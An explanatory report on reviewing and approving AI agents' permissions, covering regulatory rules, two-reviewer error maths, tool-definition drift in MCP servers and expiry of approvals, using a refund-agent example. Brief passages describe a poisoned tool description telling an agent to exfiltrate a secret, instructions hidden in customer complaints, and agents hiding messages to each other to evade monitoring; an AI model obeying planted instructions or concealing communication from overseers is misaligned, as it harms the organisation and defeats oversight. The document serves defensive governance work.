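The distinction makes some sense for ordinary software. A payroll program doesn't move to another department and keep its old permissions, as an employee might. It may do the same task with the same access for years, so reviewing it every six months could waste time. An agent is less predictable, because a new model or tool can change how it uses the same account. A careful risk analysis would consider that, but the standard doesn't require a shorter interval for agents.

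If the refund agent's account can reach the retailer's card systems, PCI DSS first requires the retailer to limit the account to the least privileges the system needs to operate. WithPCI's *7.2.5 All application and system accounts and related access privileges* sets out this rule. The agent needs to request refunds on orders, but it doesn't need to read stored card numbers. If an engineer gave it that access during testing, the retailer should remove it.

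The retailer then has to choose a review interval. In its risk analysis, it might record that the agent could pay out $180,000 in an hour at its maximum rate, that customers can influence the agent through their messages, and that the payment software enforces the $500 cap. The finance team might therefore choose to review the agent every month at first, then every three months once it has a good record. The team could also choose a yearly review if it could defend that to an assessor.

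On the review date, someone would compare the account's permissions with its function. If the agent had gained access to the loyalty-points system for a Christmas promotion and nobody had removed it in January, the review should find that access and remove it. A manager would then acknowledge that the remaining permissions were appropriate. The standard requires this acknowledgement from "management" but doesn't specify a rank, so it could come from the customer-service manager who wanted the agent.

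This is narrower than the re-review an agent may need. The account could pass even after fraudsters had learned to ask for $490 or the supplier had replaced the model, because its permissions would still suit its function. The retailer would have to examine the agent's decisions as well as its access to notice either problem.

The type of account could affect the review more than it should. If the customer-service manager let the agent work through her own login, the six-month rule for people would cover that login. But reviewers would check whether the access suited her job, and would probably conclude that it did. If the agent has a separate account, reviewers can examine the agent's own access, although the standard then sets no fixed interval for doing so.

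### Annual reviews in the Australian government

The Australian, Canadian and Pentagon provisions below date from 2023 and 2024. Governments revise their own AI rules every year or two, so a department bound by these provisions should check for later amendments before relying on the details.

Australia's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government*, which the Digital Transformation Agency issued in 2024, binds most federal departments and agencies. Each must publish a statement explaining how it uses and oversees AI, and must review that statement at least once a year, or sooner if its approach changes significantly.

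This combines a fixed date with a trigger more plainly than many voluntary documents on agents do. But the annual review concerns the department's public statement, so a department could update the statement on time without asking whether a particular agent still needed permission to send letters or change records.

A second version of the policy took effect in December 2025 and covers individual uses of AI in more detail. A department that needs the review period for one agent has to take it from that version, because the annual date for the 2024 statement doesn't set that period.

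### Higher approval for higher stakes in Canada

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers federal departments that use automated systems to make administrative decisions about people, or to help officials make them. The department first completes a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system at one of four levels. The 2023 version of the directive attached these demands to each level:

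| Level | Expected effects | Experts consulted | Approval needed to operate | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | None | No special approval | The system may decide |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | At least one | No special approval | The system may decide |
| III | High, lasting and hard to reverse | At least one | Deputy head of the department | A human |
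| IV | Very high, permanent and irreversible | At least two | Treasury Board | A human |

A deputy head is the senior official who runs a department, and the Treasury Board is a committee of ministers, so a level IV system needs approval from outside the department that wants to use it. This removes one conflict of interest, since a department under pressure to clear a backlog can't approve its own most dangerous system.

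The experts might come from a university, another public body or a specialist company, and the department must publish their review or a summary of it. Criticism from two experts could embarrass the department, but it can start the system without their agreement, so they aren't second reviewers in the strict sense.

The directive could apply directly to an AI agent, because its scope depends on the decision being made, not the technology. If a department let an agent decide who receives a disability benefit, the agent would need a rating. The directive doesn't bind private retailers, but if one used the same levels, a wrongly refused $40 refund would sit at level I or II, where the system could decide without approval from the top of the organisation. However, the levels measure the effects on the person concerned, while the retailer mainly worries about how much it could lose in total.

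### Who may waive safeguards in US agencies

In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets minimum safeguards for federal agencies' use of high-impact AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. The safeguards include testing before use, an impact assessment, ongoing monitoring and human oversight. Agencies had a year to put them in place.

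An agency's chief AI officer may waive any of the safeguards for a particular system, but only if the safeguard would increase the overall risk to safety or rights or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical work. The officer must consult other relevant officials and put the decision in writing, based on an assessment of that system's risks. The officer must also track waivers and report them to OMB.

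This rule fixes who may waive a protection but leaves the agency to approve individual capabilities. If an agency's agent helped decide which families lost housing assistance, a programme manager who wanted to skip the required testing to meet a deadline would have to persuade the chief AI officer to waive it. The memorandum also expects that officer to promote the agency's use of AI, so the person who decides on waivers has a reason to want the system running. Reporting waivers to OMB gives people outside the agency a chance to notice a bad one, but only after the officer has granted it.

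### Two senior reviews for autonomous weapons

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, fixes the rank of the approvers and when they decide. Its January 2023 version requires senior officials to review certain weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. They review these weapons before formal development and again before the weapons go to the forces that will use them.

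Three officials must approve before development, and three must approve again before fielding. Two are the same both times: the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. The third is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

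The World Economic Forum's playbook also has one approval before building and one before release, but the directive makes it harder for one person to hold every role because the officials run different parts of the department.

Several kinds of weapon don't need this review. One is an operator-supervised system that defends a base or crewed vehicle against missile attacks that may leave no time for a person to approve each shot. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review for urgent military need.

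The directive excludes cyber tools and systems that aren't weapons, so it wouldn't cover an agent that orders spare parts or answers soldiers' questions about pay. Extending it to such agents would make little sense, because three of the department's most senior officials couldn't review them all.

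## When a second reviewer catches more errors

Several of these rules require two people to agree. A formula shows how much protection an organisation loses when both tend to make the same mistakes.

### The chance that both reviewers miss

Suppose an employee who checks refund claims alone approves 20 of every 100 bad ones. Her miss rate, m, is 20%. If a colleague must also approve each claim, the share of bad claims that gets past both of them is

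m × P(second misses | first missed)

The second term is the probability that her colleague misses a bad claim, given that she missed it. If he misses 20% of the bad claims she let through, the retailer pays only four of every 100 bad claims.

His miss rate across all bad claims may also be 20%, but the formula requires his miss rate on the claims that fooled her, which tend to be the convincing ones. Suppose half the bad claims are clumsy and half are skilful, and each reviewer misses 5% of the clumsy ones and 35% of the skilful ones. Each reviewer still misses 20% overall, but 6.25% of bad claims get past both, even if the reviewers never speak to each other or see each other's decisions.

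Engineers who study nuclear accidents have dealt with this problem for decades. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, a draft for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, considered one worker checking another. They pointed out that squaring a single error rate assumes the two have no influence on each other, which they called "most unusual". Their method, known as THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), asks the analyst to choose one of five levels of dependence. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, reproduce the formulas from the handbook's 1983 edition. Applied to two reviewers who would each miss 20% alone, they give these results:

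| Dependence | Second reviewer's miss rate after the first has missed | With m = 20% | Bad requests that both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | m | 20% | 4% |
| Low | (1 + 19m) / 20 | 24% | 4.8% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6m) / 7 | 31% | 6.3% |
| High | (1 + m) / 2 | 60% | 12% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 20% |

Each of the three middle formulas is a weighted average of the reviewer's ordinary miss rate and 100%. The formula for high dependence weights the two equally, so the second reviewer catches eight of the 20 bad claims that the first one missed, instead of the 16 that an independent reviewer would catch.

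The weights (5%, 14.3% and 50%) look more precise than they are. According to Yang and Park, nobody documented a technical basis for them, and the handbook recommended revising them once data became available. Analysts have used them unchanged for over forty years.

Yang and Park tried to estimate the weights from the errors of student operators on a nuclear plant simulator. Their estimates for eight pairs of actions ranged from about 20% to 100%, but each relied on only one or two trials in which both actions failed. The data also come from operators doing successive tasks, which may not resemble one person checking another's work. The table shows how much dependence could matter, but it can't predict what two employees at the retailer would miss.

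It also assumes that people work as carefully in a pair as they do alone. Suppose each reviewer relaxes because the other is there, and now misses 35% of bad claims. If the second reviewer misses 60% of the bad claims that got past the first, the pair misses 21%, slightly more than one careful reviewer would.

Relaxing alone would not have made the pair worse than one careful reviewer. Two independent reviewers who each missed 35% would together miss about 12%. Each could miss as many as 44% and the pair would still do better than one careful reviewer. The pair does worse only because its members both relax and tend to miss the same claims. A manager choosing between making reviewers more diligent and making their mistakes less alike shouldn't assume that diligence matters more.

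### The cost of refusing good requests

A second reviewer also wrongly refuses some good claims. If either reviewer can refuse a claim, and each wrongly refuses 5% of good ones, two independent reviewers together refuse 9.75% of good claims. The more their mistakes overlap, the closer this figure gets to 5%. More independent reviewers therefore catch more bad claims but also refuse more good ones.

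When most requests are good, adding a second reviewer can block many more good requests than bad ones. Suppose ten of the retailer's 300 daily claims are bad. Over a five-day week, one careful employee would pay ten bad claims and wrongly refuse about 72 good ones. Two independent reviewers would pay two bad claims and refuse about 141 good ones. The second reviewer would stop eight bad refunds but also deny refunds to about 69 additional honest customers, at least until they complain.

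The retailer could reduce this drawback by having a third person settle disagreements. It could also require a second review only for requests where a wrongful approval does much more harm than a wrongful refusal. A request for standing approval of the refund capability might qualify, since refusing it only means that employees issue refunds by hand for another few months.

The rule for combining reviewers' decisions matters as much as the number of reviewers. Suppose the customer-service team needs only one approval and can take a refused request to a second reviewer. A bad request then has two chances to get through. If each reviewer independently misses 20% of bad requests, 36% of bad requests will be approved.

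### Catching mistakes and stopping a dishonest insider

Organisations use a second reviewer to catch mistakes and to stop a dishonest insider, and a pair of reviewers can be good at one and poor at the other.

Two clerks who trained together, use the same checklist and dislike each other would probably miss the same forged receipts, but neither could easily talk the other into a fraud. If the customer-service manager's second reviewer were a fraud specialist who reported to her, he would catch many of her honest mistakes because he would know things she doesn't. But she could pressure him to approve a request she knew was bad.

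A second reviewer needs different evidence, knowledge or methods from the first to catch mistakes the first missed. If the aim is to stop an insider, the two need separate interests, and neither should be able to use the other's login or decide the other's pay. The second reviewer must also understand the request well enough to know what he is authorising, because otherwise the insider can lie to him about it.

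The formula is less useful for fraud, because a dishonest employee can choose which requests her colleague sees and when. If she knows that he skims claims on Friday afternoons, she can submit a false one then. His miss rate on ordinary bad claims would understate his chance of missing hers.

A clean record isn't much reassurance either. Insider threats may be unlikely on any given day but are very likely over time, the political scientist Scott Sagan told Stanford News (*Insider threats often go undetected in high-security organizations, Stanford scholar finds*). A retailer that has never caught an employee abusing the refund system may still need protection against such abuse, especially if one person can raise an agent's refund limit and leave it raised for months.

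### How more checking can reduce safety

After the attacks of September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) warned that more guards could make the facilities less secure. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Norman (2004) summarises the three ways this could happen.

In a common-mode failure, a single cause defeats several safeguards at once. Norman's example is the DC-10 airliner, whose redundant hydraulic lines ran through the same part of the fuselage. An accident that destroyed that part cut all of them. Similarly, a faulty test report could defeat both of the retailer's approvals.

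Reviewers may also shirk, each doing less because others are checking too. More than 100 people reviewed NASA's Genesis spacecraft, but it crashed, apparently because switches had been installed upside down. Norman cites this case and suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the problem. He may be right, but we can't tell from the crash alone, because the reviewers might all have relied on the same incorrect drawing.

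The third is overcompensation, where people take more risk because they feel protected. The retailer might raise the refund limit because two people now check each claim. Suppose the limit is $500 and every bad claim is for the full amount. With one reviewer who misses 20% of bad claims, the retailer loses an average of $100 per bad claim. Two highly dependent reviewers, who together miss 12%, reduce this to $60. Raising the limit to about $830 would bring the average loss back to $100, so the retailer would be paying for a second reviewer without reducing its loss per bad claim.

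Sagan illustrated shirking with a guard who is 75% effective alone, and assumed that each additional guard makes every guard 15 percentage points less effective, so six guards give no protection at all. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that this result depends heavily on the assumption. If each new guard instead reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level, total protection rises well above the peak in Sagan's model and never collapses. With a 5% reduction, it quickly approaches 100%.

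Even Sagan's harsher assumption isn't an argument against a second person. Two guards would each be 60% effective, and together they would be 84% effective if their failures were otherwise independent. A third guard would lower the total slightly, to 83%. On these numbers, a company that wants five people to sign a manifest should worry more about shirking than one that wants two.

Nobody has measured where real organisations fall on these curves. Bunn noted that there was no public data on how strong the effects were, and that other effects work in the opposite direction. For example, a larger guard force may stand its ground when a smaller one, expecting to lose, might run away. With more guards, a facility can also have two people present wherever a single insider could cause a catastrophe.

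Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a simple security system in *How a System Backfires* and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including common-mode failure. But a simulation can show only what follows from its assumptions. Sagan said at Stanford's security research centre (CISAC, 2017) that his exchange with Bunn had made them both realise how little good empirical work existed on insider threats.

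### Making two reviews more independent

Sagan's argument is a good reason not to assume that adding a signature has improved safety. It's a weaker reason to do without a second reviewer, because an organisation can change what the reviewers see, how they work and their workload.

A second reviewer catches more errors when working from separate evidence. In an example from Swain and Guttmann, a customer gives a tax firm believable but false expense records. The firm may do its sums perfectly and still produce a false return, because it depends entirely on the customer's figures. If the customer also prepares his own return, his arithmetic errors and the firm's can be independent. Using a different method also helps. Someone who checks a column of figures by adding it from the top again may well repeat the original slip, but is less likely to do so when adding from the bottom.

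The retailer's head of finance could take refund records straight from the payment system instead of reading the customer-service manager's summary. He could also test the agent on claims that previously fooled employees, while the manager tests it on 1,000 typical ones. If he works only from her report, he is in much the same position as the tax firm.

A senior reviewer may not be an independent one. Swain and Guttmann considered a hypothetical supervisor who relies on his staff to reopen a valve after maintenance. They estimated that a maintenance worker would forget 5% of the time, and that the supervisor would wrongly believe the job was done in 90% of those cases. Together they would still fail 4.5% of the time, so in the handbook they tell analysts to give the supervisor no credit for catching the error. The retailer could easily have the same problem, because a head of finance who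 asks "have we tested this?" and accepts a yes adds very little to the review.

Swain and Guttmann also expected dependence to increase with similarity in status, training and responsibility. This favours a second reviewer from finance over another customer-service manager, if the finance reviewer knows enough about refunds to judge the request.

Hiding the first reviewer's answer until the second has decided deals with only one source of dependence between them. R. L. Boring, of Idaho National Laboratory, argues that dependence comes from shared conditions that affect performance, not simply from one error causing another. A newer model from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission covers how the first failure changes the context in which people take later actions. For the refund agent, the faulty test report is a shared condition, and the manager's signature changes the context in which the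 head of finance decides. Hiding her signature still leaves both of them relying on the faulty report, and it may also hide a useful warning she wrote next to it. The two could decide separately and then compare their reasons.

Rotating who reviews whose work makes collusion harder, as NIST intends, and may also stop two people from settling into the same habits. But if the retailer rotates the job among twenty people, a dishonest employee has more potential accomplices, and each reviewer gets less practice. Having software choose at random from a small group of trained reviewers would avoid some of these problems.

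**Limits on workload.** Suppose the finance colleague has two hours a day for refunds. Checking all 300 claims would give him 24 seconds for each, while checking only 60 would give him two minutes. He could check the 40 largest claims and a random 20 from the rest, so that no customer or employee could be sure of avoiding review. A later section covers how many approvals real reviewers handle.

Bunn notes that when a facility strengthens its guard force by making the existing guards work longer hours, they may be tired and demoralised. The retailer would risk the same thing if it assigned second reviews to people who already had full-time jobs.

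The retailer can plant refund claims it knows are bad and see who approves them, with the payment software set to block any payout. Bunn recommends similar performance tests for guards, in which mock attackers try to break in, but he points out that these tests aren't fully realistic because the guards know when one is happening. Planted claims can avoid that problem if they look ordinary and arrive without warning.

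With enough test cases, the retailer could measure the dependence between its reviewers using Yang and Park's formula for estimating THERP weights. Suppose the retailer plants 100 bad claims and the first reviewer misses 20. If the second reviewer's ordinary miss rate is 20% and the two are independent, he should miss four of those 20. If he misses 12, that is eight more than expected, out of a possible 16, so the dependence is 50%, the handbook's "high" level.

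Twelve misses out of 20 is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 39% to 78%, so the retailer would need several hundred planted claims to tell a good pair of reviewers from a mediocre one. Planting tests is easy with refunds, which arrive every day, but harder with requests for new capabilities. For those, the retailer could occasionally add an error to a draft manifest, such as a limit of $5,000 where the request said $500, and see whether both owners notice.

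All of these measures take time, and some employees will look for ways around them. Norman adds this to Sagan's list as a fourth problem, arguing that when security gets in the way of work, the most dedicated workers defeat it, for example by propping open a locked door with a waste basket. At the retailer, the customer-service manager might message her finance colleague that a request is fine and the customer is waiting. This wouldn't break the two-person rule, but his review would no longer be blind.

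### An AI as the second reviewer

A second agent could check all 300 refund claims in minutes without getting tired, which would solve the staffing problem. But it may be much more likely than a human colleague to repeat the first agent's mistakes, because the two agents may share a model and read the same complaint.

A reviewer's accuracy when tested alone can therefore be misleading. Suppose the refund agent wrongly approves ten of every 100 bad claims. A second agent on the same model also misses ten, including seven that the first agent missed. An employee misses 20, but only three of these are among the first agent's ten. The employee makes twice as many errors as the second agent, yet the retailer pays three bad claims with her as the reviewer and seven with the second agent. These numbers are invented, but a test could find the real ones by counting the errors each reviewer shares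 with the refund agent, as well as each one's total.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda from the security company Irregular, RAND and others, argues that the traditional assumptions behind multi-party authorization "do not work for AI agents". Multi-party authorization requires more than one party to approve an action, and it works when reviewers bring different context and make relatively uncorrelated errors. Agents trained on similar data probably share blind spots, and the same malicious inputs may fool them all. Having one agent act and another review the action is therefore a weaker safeguard than dividing those roles between separate people.

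This is expert reasoning, and the agenda doesn't measure how often agents' errors coincide. The paper discloses that one co-author co-founded a start-up that sells tools for overseeing agents, so he could profit if companies took the advice. But Swain and Guttmann reason the same way about people with similar training, and the reasoning applies more strongly to two copies of one model. It's a serious objection to the six cyber agencies' suggestion that actions with moderate stakes could go ahead when several agents agree, without a human taking part.

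Using a different supplier's model for the second agent would help if the two models had different weaknesses, though they might still have learned from much of the same material. Limiting what the second agent sees would help with instructions hidden in the complaint. If it saw the order, the amount and the customer's refund history, but neither the complaint nor the first agent's explanation, a hidden instruction couldn't reach it directly. But it also couldn't judge whether the complaint was plausible, so it would be checking only part of the decision.

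An agent may be more useful as a second reviewer for a human. The objection from Gekker and colleagues concerns agents replacing people on both sides of the check, and an employee's mistakes may differ a good deal from a model's. But an employee who sees the agent's answer first may just accept it. If she instead decides first and the agent then looks for problems, she can reconsider the claims they disagree on.

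Making the second reviewer a human again for the agent's own refunds brings back the problem of fatigue and rubber-stamping, as Gekker and colleagues also warn. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) examines several failures, including oversight that becomes overloaded before humans can intervene. IMDA suggested shorter requests, and Gekker and colleagues propose research on letting the reviewer check a summarized request against the original data. That check is important if an agent writes the summary, because otherwise the reviewer depends on the system she is reviewing.

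An AI reviewer also changes the problem of dishonest insiders. The retailer's clerks can't bribe it or threaten its job, but an engineer who can edit both agents' instructions effectively controls both the action and its review. The retailer would need to give different people control of the two agents and require a second person to approve changes to either one. Reid and colleagues also raise the possibility that agents might evade monitoring by hiding messages to each other in ordinary-looking output, which separate administrators wouldn't necessarily notice.

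Some of the second agent's work doesn't need an AI. Payment software that enforces the fixed rules described earlier will give the same answer however persuasive the complaint is. It will miss a false claim that satisfies every rule, so it can't replace a reviewer's judgement. But its mistakes have little in common with a language model's, so it is a more useful check on the refund agent than such simple software might seem.

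## Fixed review dates, triggers and expiry

Two people reviewing a manifest can judge the agent only as it is that day, however careful they are. Its tools, its work and the people responsible for it later change. Fixed review dates, triggers and expiry are ways to catch these changes, but each misses different ones.

### Why an approved manifest goes out of date

Some permissions last longer than the task they were granted for. If the retailer recalls a faulty kettle, it might let the refund agent pay customers before they return the goods. The agent may still have that permission after the recall ends in March. Microsoft's *Create Access Packages for Agent Resource Assignments* warns that permissions granted directly to an agent persist indefinitely.

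Tools also change while keeping their names. Many agents reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which a server publishes each tool's name, description and permitted inputs. *ToolContractGate* (2026) points out that an operator may approve a tool's name while its interface, access requirements and side effects keep changing.

*SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) describes a real change to Desktop Commander's tool for running commands on a computer. In one version, the agent supplied a command and a time limit. In the next, it could also choose the shell, the program that interprets the command. Every old request still worked, so nobody saw an error. But a company that had restricted commands with one shell in mind could no longer be sure what a command would do.

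Changes like this are common in the public registry of MCP servers. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) compared successive versions of 8,900 servers and found that 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or internet address, and 40.6% had made at least one silent change, such as a rewritten description under the same identifiers. Many of those rewrites were probably harmless. More worryingly, 370 servers had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but users can't tell from the registry whether a move was a migration or a takeover. The registry doesn't record versions of the tool definitions, so these figures leave out changes in what the tools do.

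Small additions can make a manifest out of date without anyone noticing, just as a change of model can. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) uses the term "authority drift" for changes in what an agent is able or allowed to do while its model and code look the same. Giving the agent a login with broader access would count, as would removing an approval step.

*Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a company replaces a login that gives access to its whole workspace with narrower logins for each task. Several releases later, a coding agent working from an old copy of the software adds a connection that uses the broad login because it is convenient. The tests pass because the test system authorises every tool, and the deployed agent gains powers that nobody meant to grant.

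Finally, an agent's owner may leave the company. In Entra, Microsoft's identity system, each agent has a sponsor, whom Microsoft expects to understand the agent's business purpose and judge whether the company still needs it. When a sponsor leaves, Entra passes the role to the sponsor's manager, according to Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization*. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* adds that Entra sends no notification of this change unless the company sets one up. The retailer's operations director could therefore become the refund agent's sponsor without having read its manifest.

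### How long an unsafe permission lasts

A simple model shows what fixed review dates can achieve. A permission turns unsafe at a random moment, and reviews come every T days, so the next one is T/2 days away on average. Each review catches the problem with probability d. Catching it takes 1/d reviews on average, and each one after the first adds T days. The expected exposure, or average time the agent holds the unsafe permission, is

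T/2 + T(1/d − 1) = T(1/d − 1/2)

Quarterly reviews (T = 90) that catch half of the unsafe permissions leave an expected exposure of 135 days. Half-yearly reviews (T = 180) that catch 90% leave about 110 days, so the less frequent reviews do better. If the half-yearly reviews caught only 80%, the two schedules would leave the same exposure.

When total review time is fixed, more frequent reviews also leave less time for each decision. A company with 400 agents, each with 25 permissions, has 10,000 permissions to review. Quarterly reviews require 40,000 decisions a year, or about 1,333 hours at two minutes each. Reviewing twice a year would allow four minutes per decision in the same number of hours. We can't tell from the model whether the extra two minutes would raise the catch rate from 50% to 80%, and I wouldn't assume they would.

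 A company could find out by planting unsafe permissions in a review, much as the retailer might plant bad refund claims.

The company could also review riskier permissions more often. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, lists using a single review interval for all agents as a common mistake. If the company reviewed its 1,000 riskiest permissions monthly at three minutes each, and the other 9,000 every six months at two minutes each, it would need 1,200 hours a year. Even at a 50% catch rate, the expected exposure for the riskiest permissions would fall to 45 days.

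The model's least plausible assumption is that every review has the same chance of catching a problem. A manager who overlooked a problem in January will often overlook it again in April. Suppose half of the problems are obvious and each review has a 90% chance of catching them, while the other half are obscure and the chance is 10%. The average catch rate is still 50%, but the expected exposure under quarterly reviews rises from 135 days to 455.

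The model also assumes that a refusal takes effect at once, but Microsoft says that in Entra's access reviews, a decision made on the first day of a ten-day review does not take effect until the tenth. Each review also uses a snapshot taken at the start, so it leaves later changes to the next cycle.

The formula also assumes that nobody notices the problem between reviews, which is pessimistic if customers complain, and that the problem begins at a random time, which is optimistic if a dishonest employee waits until the day after a review. It counts days rather than losses, even though an agent that can pay out $180,000 in an hour could do more damage in a morning than one with needless access to old delivery notes would do in a year.

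There is little evidence for choosing the review interval T. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) notes that an earlier security study called for periodic rescanning of tools but didn't specify an interval or measure a rate of change. The paper's own 89 days of data cover registry descriptions, so they can't be used to set an interval for checking live tools either.

### Tying an approval to a version

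A trigger can bring a review forward to the day something changes, but only if somebody notices the change and agrees that it calls for a review. The World Economic Forum's triggers rely on staff to do both. Software can do part of this work if the approval covers an exact version of the agent.

When the retailer approves the refund agent, it records the model version, the tool definitions and the settings. Software turns this record into a hash, a short code that changes if anything in the record changes. The software later computes a hash for the running agent in the same way. If the two hashes differ, the software suspends the approval and notifies the approver of what has changed.

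In *Response to Consultation*, Erik P proposes that financial firms put a checkpoint between an AI agent and its tools. The checkpoint would refuse an action whenever the agent's running configuration no longer matched the approved one. He submitted the proposal as an individual to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, applies the idea to tools. In his hypothetical case, a company approved an outside server months ago, and an updated tool description now contains an instruction for the agent to read a secret and send it to the server. The company's gateway detects that the description's hash has changed and quarantines the server until someone reviews it. He reports no measurements of how well this design works.

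Few products seem to require a new approval when a tool begins to accept a wider range of inputs. Ameur and colleagues examined eight products that connect agents to tools or scan the tools for problems. They could determine the behaviour of six, and none of the six required one. In VS Code, a popular code editor, the approval stays attached to the tool's name.

An exact comparison has an obvious drawback, which is that it suspends approvals for trivial changes. Ameur and colleagues counted how often different rules would have required a new approval across 604 releases of 39 servers, published over 21 months:

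| Somebody must approve again when | New approvals | Changes that need no new approval |
|---|---|---|
| Anything in the tool's definition changes | 2,004 | New behaviour under the same definition |
| The permitted inputs change | 1,197 | As above, and new descriptions |
| The new inputs may allow something the old ones didn't | 645 | As above, and most tighter limits on inputs |
| Old requests might stop working | 617 | New behaviour, new descriptions and 412 changes that widened the inputs |

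The third rule seems to offer the best trade-off. It requires only 28 more approvals than the fourth and stops all 412 widening changes. But it doesn't cover descriptions, so the poisoned description in Podala Narasimha's example would get through. A company could use the third rule for inputs and have software or a person screen new descriptions separately.

Ameur and colleagues warn that even 645 requests could invite rubber-stamping. They examined the 412 widening changes and confirmed 76 in which the new input affected something important, such as where data went or what the tool acted on. There may be more, but many of the requests would concern harmless details. Their sample wasn't random, and a few servers produced most of the important changes, so another company's workload could be quite different.

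*When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) describes how an agent can prepare a request for one version of a tool but send it after an update, reconnection or rollback has put different code behind the same name. The request is still valid, but it may go to a different destination or have a different effect. If an employee takes an hour to approve a large refund, the software should compare the tool versions again just before it sends the money.

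### Changes that a comparison misses

A tool's behavior can change while its version number stays the same. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent identical requests to 59 tools on 16 real servers over eleven weeks. The answers from seven tools changed, although the recorded versions of their servers did not.

None of the seven was a known attack. Three reported the weather, so their answers ought to change. Another three gave different error messages after the researchers reinstalled the same versions of the servers, because the installation fetched a different version of a supporting library. The seventh recommended technical documents, and its answers drifted until they no longer matched the originals at all by day 55. An agent relying on those recommendations would have been using a different tool from the one its owner approved.

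Chen and colleagues propose recording a tool's answers to test requests when it is approved, then repeating the requests later to see whether the answers have changed. They tried this on an agent doing 16 tasks with tools they had secretly replaced with faulty ones. The agent received wrong data in 15 tasks without the check and in nine with it. Two faulty tools passed every time because no request tested the behaviour that differed from the original. The method also can't detect a tool that gives correct answers while copying customers' data elsewhere.

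Other changes happen outside the software, so the retailer cannot detect them by comparing versions. The kettle recall may end, the sponsor may leave, or fraudsters may learn to claim $490. The retailer could connect some of these events to a trigger, for example by having the personnel system start a re-review whenever a sponsor resigns. For the rest, it needs a review date, or an expiry date set when it grants the permission. An expiry date suits the kettle recall because the retailer knows roughly when the task will end.

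### Whether continuous checks should replace periodic review

Some security specialists think periodic review is the wrong tool for agents. Cloud Security Alliance's *Rethinking Authorization for the Age of Agentic AI* argues that certification campaigns and similar controls are based on the assumption that requests are mostly human, predictable and slow. NHIMG's *Why do autonomous agents make traditional access reviews less effective?* points out that an agent can obtain access, use it and give it up within one session. A manager reviewing permissions at the end of the quarter would find nothing wrong, because that access would no longer be listed.

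The other complaint is the volume of reviews. Wagner, a speaker on an EM360Tech podcast, says that "certification fatigue results in rubber stamping" and that certifying access fast enough to keep up with agents is "literally impossible". Okta's *Are you AI-ready?* recommends replacing standing access with credentials that expire in minutes and a fresh check of every operation, and Okta sells software for this.

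These arguments are convincing about misuse that begins and ends between two review dates. They are a weaker case for abolishing reviews, because a continuous check can only apply a policy that somebody has already chosen. For example, software can enforce the $500 cap, but the retailer still has to decide when to lower it.

AWS, which also sells the relevant software, recommends combining continual automated checks with scheduled human reviews. Under its guidance, software continually scans every agent's permissions, compares them with activity logs and alerts the security team as soon as a permission changes. Staff deal with the findings each week. People also carry out a separate formal review, at intervals that depend on the agent's risk, to judge what the logs can't show, such as whether an unused permission is needed for upcoming work or whether a recent change was expected. AWS argues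 that automation alone "produces findings no one acts on", while manual reviews alone happen too rarely.

How often an agent uses a permission is a poor guide to whether the agent should keep it. Microsoft's *Automate access review management tasks* gives the example of a review that recommends removing anyone who hasn't signed in for 30 days. Applied to agents, that rule would flag one that only prepares the annual accounts, but not a refund agent that fraudsters exploit every day.

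When permissions last only minutes, people cannot usefully review each one. NHIMG suggests that they instead review the policy for issuing permissions, the exceptions to it and who owns the system. It also reports that teams in highly regulated settings often keep quarterly certification as a baseline alongside continuous checks. Under this arrangement, the retailer's software would check each refund against the cap, and a person would decide every few months whether the cap and the agent are still appropriate.

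### When nobody answers

A review date has little effect if nothing happens when people miss it. In Microsoft Entra's reviews of employees' access, the administrator chooses in advance whether a missed review will leave the access unchanged, remove it, approve it, or follow the software's recommendation. Microsoft's *Review access to groups and applications in access reviews* explains that if a reviewer chooses "Don't know", the employee keeps the access.

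Entra can set an end date on an agent's package of permissions. The sponsor receives a warning as the date approaches and may request an extension, which can require a new approval. Microsoft says that if the sponsor does nothing, the package expires and the agent loses its access.

Suppose, in the exposure model, that reviewers answer 70% of quarterly requests and catch 70% of the unsafe permissions they look at. If permissions stay in place when reviewers don't answer, the overall catch rate is 49% and the expected exposure is about 139 days. If unanswered requests instead lead to expiry, unsafe permissions that nobody reviewed also end, so the catch rate rises to 79% and the exposure falls to about 69 days.

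But safe permissions would also expire when managers didn't respond. In the company with 10,000 permissions, 3,000 would lapse every quarter, and most would probably still be needed. After one or two of these lapses caused failures, managers might renew everything without reading it, which would remove the benefit of expiry. Expiry therefore suits dangerous permissions that the company can tolerate losing.

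Erik P makes a similar distinction when software can't confirm that an approval is still valid. Payments and irreversible actions should stop. A machine that moves should lose the ability to move but keep its monitoring. For minor, reversible actions, the agent could rely on its last confirmed approval for a limited time.

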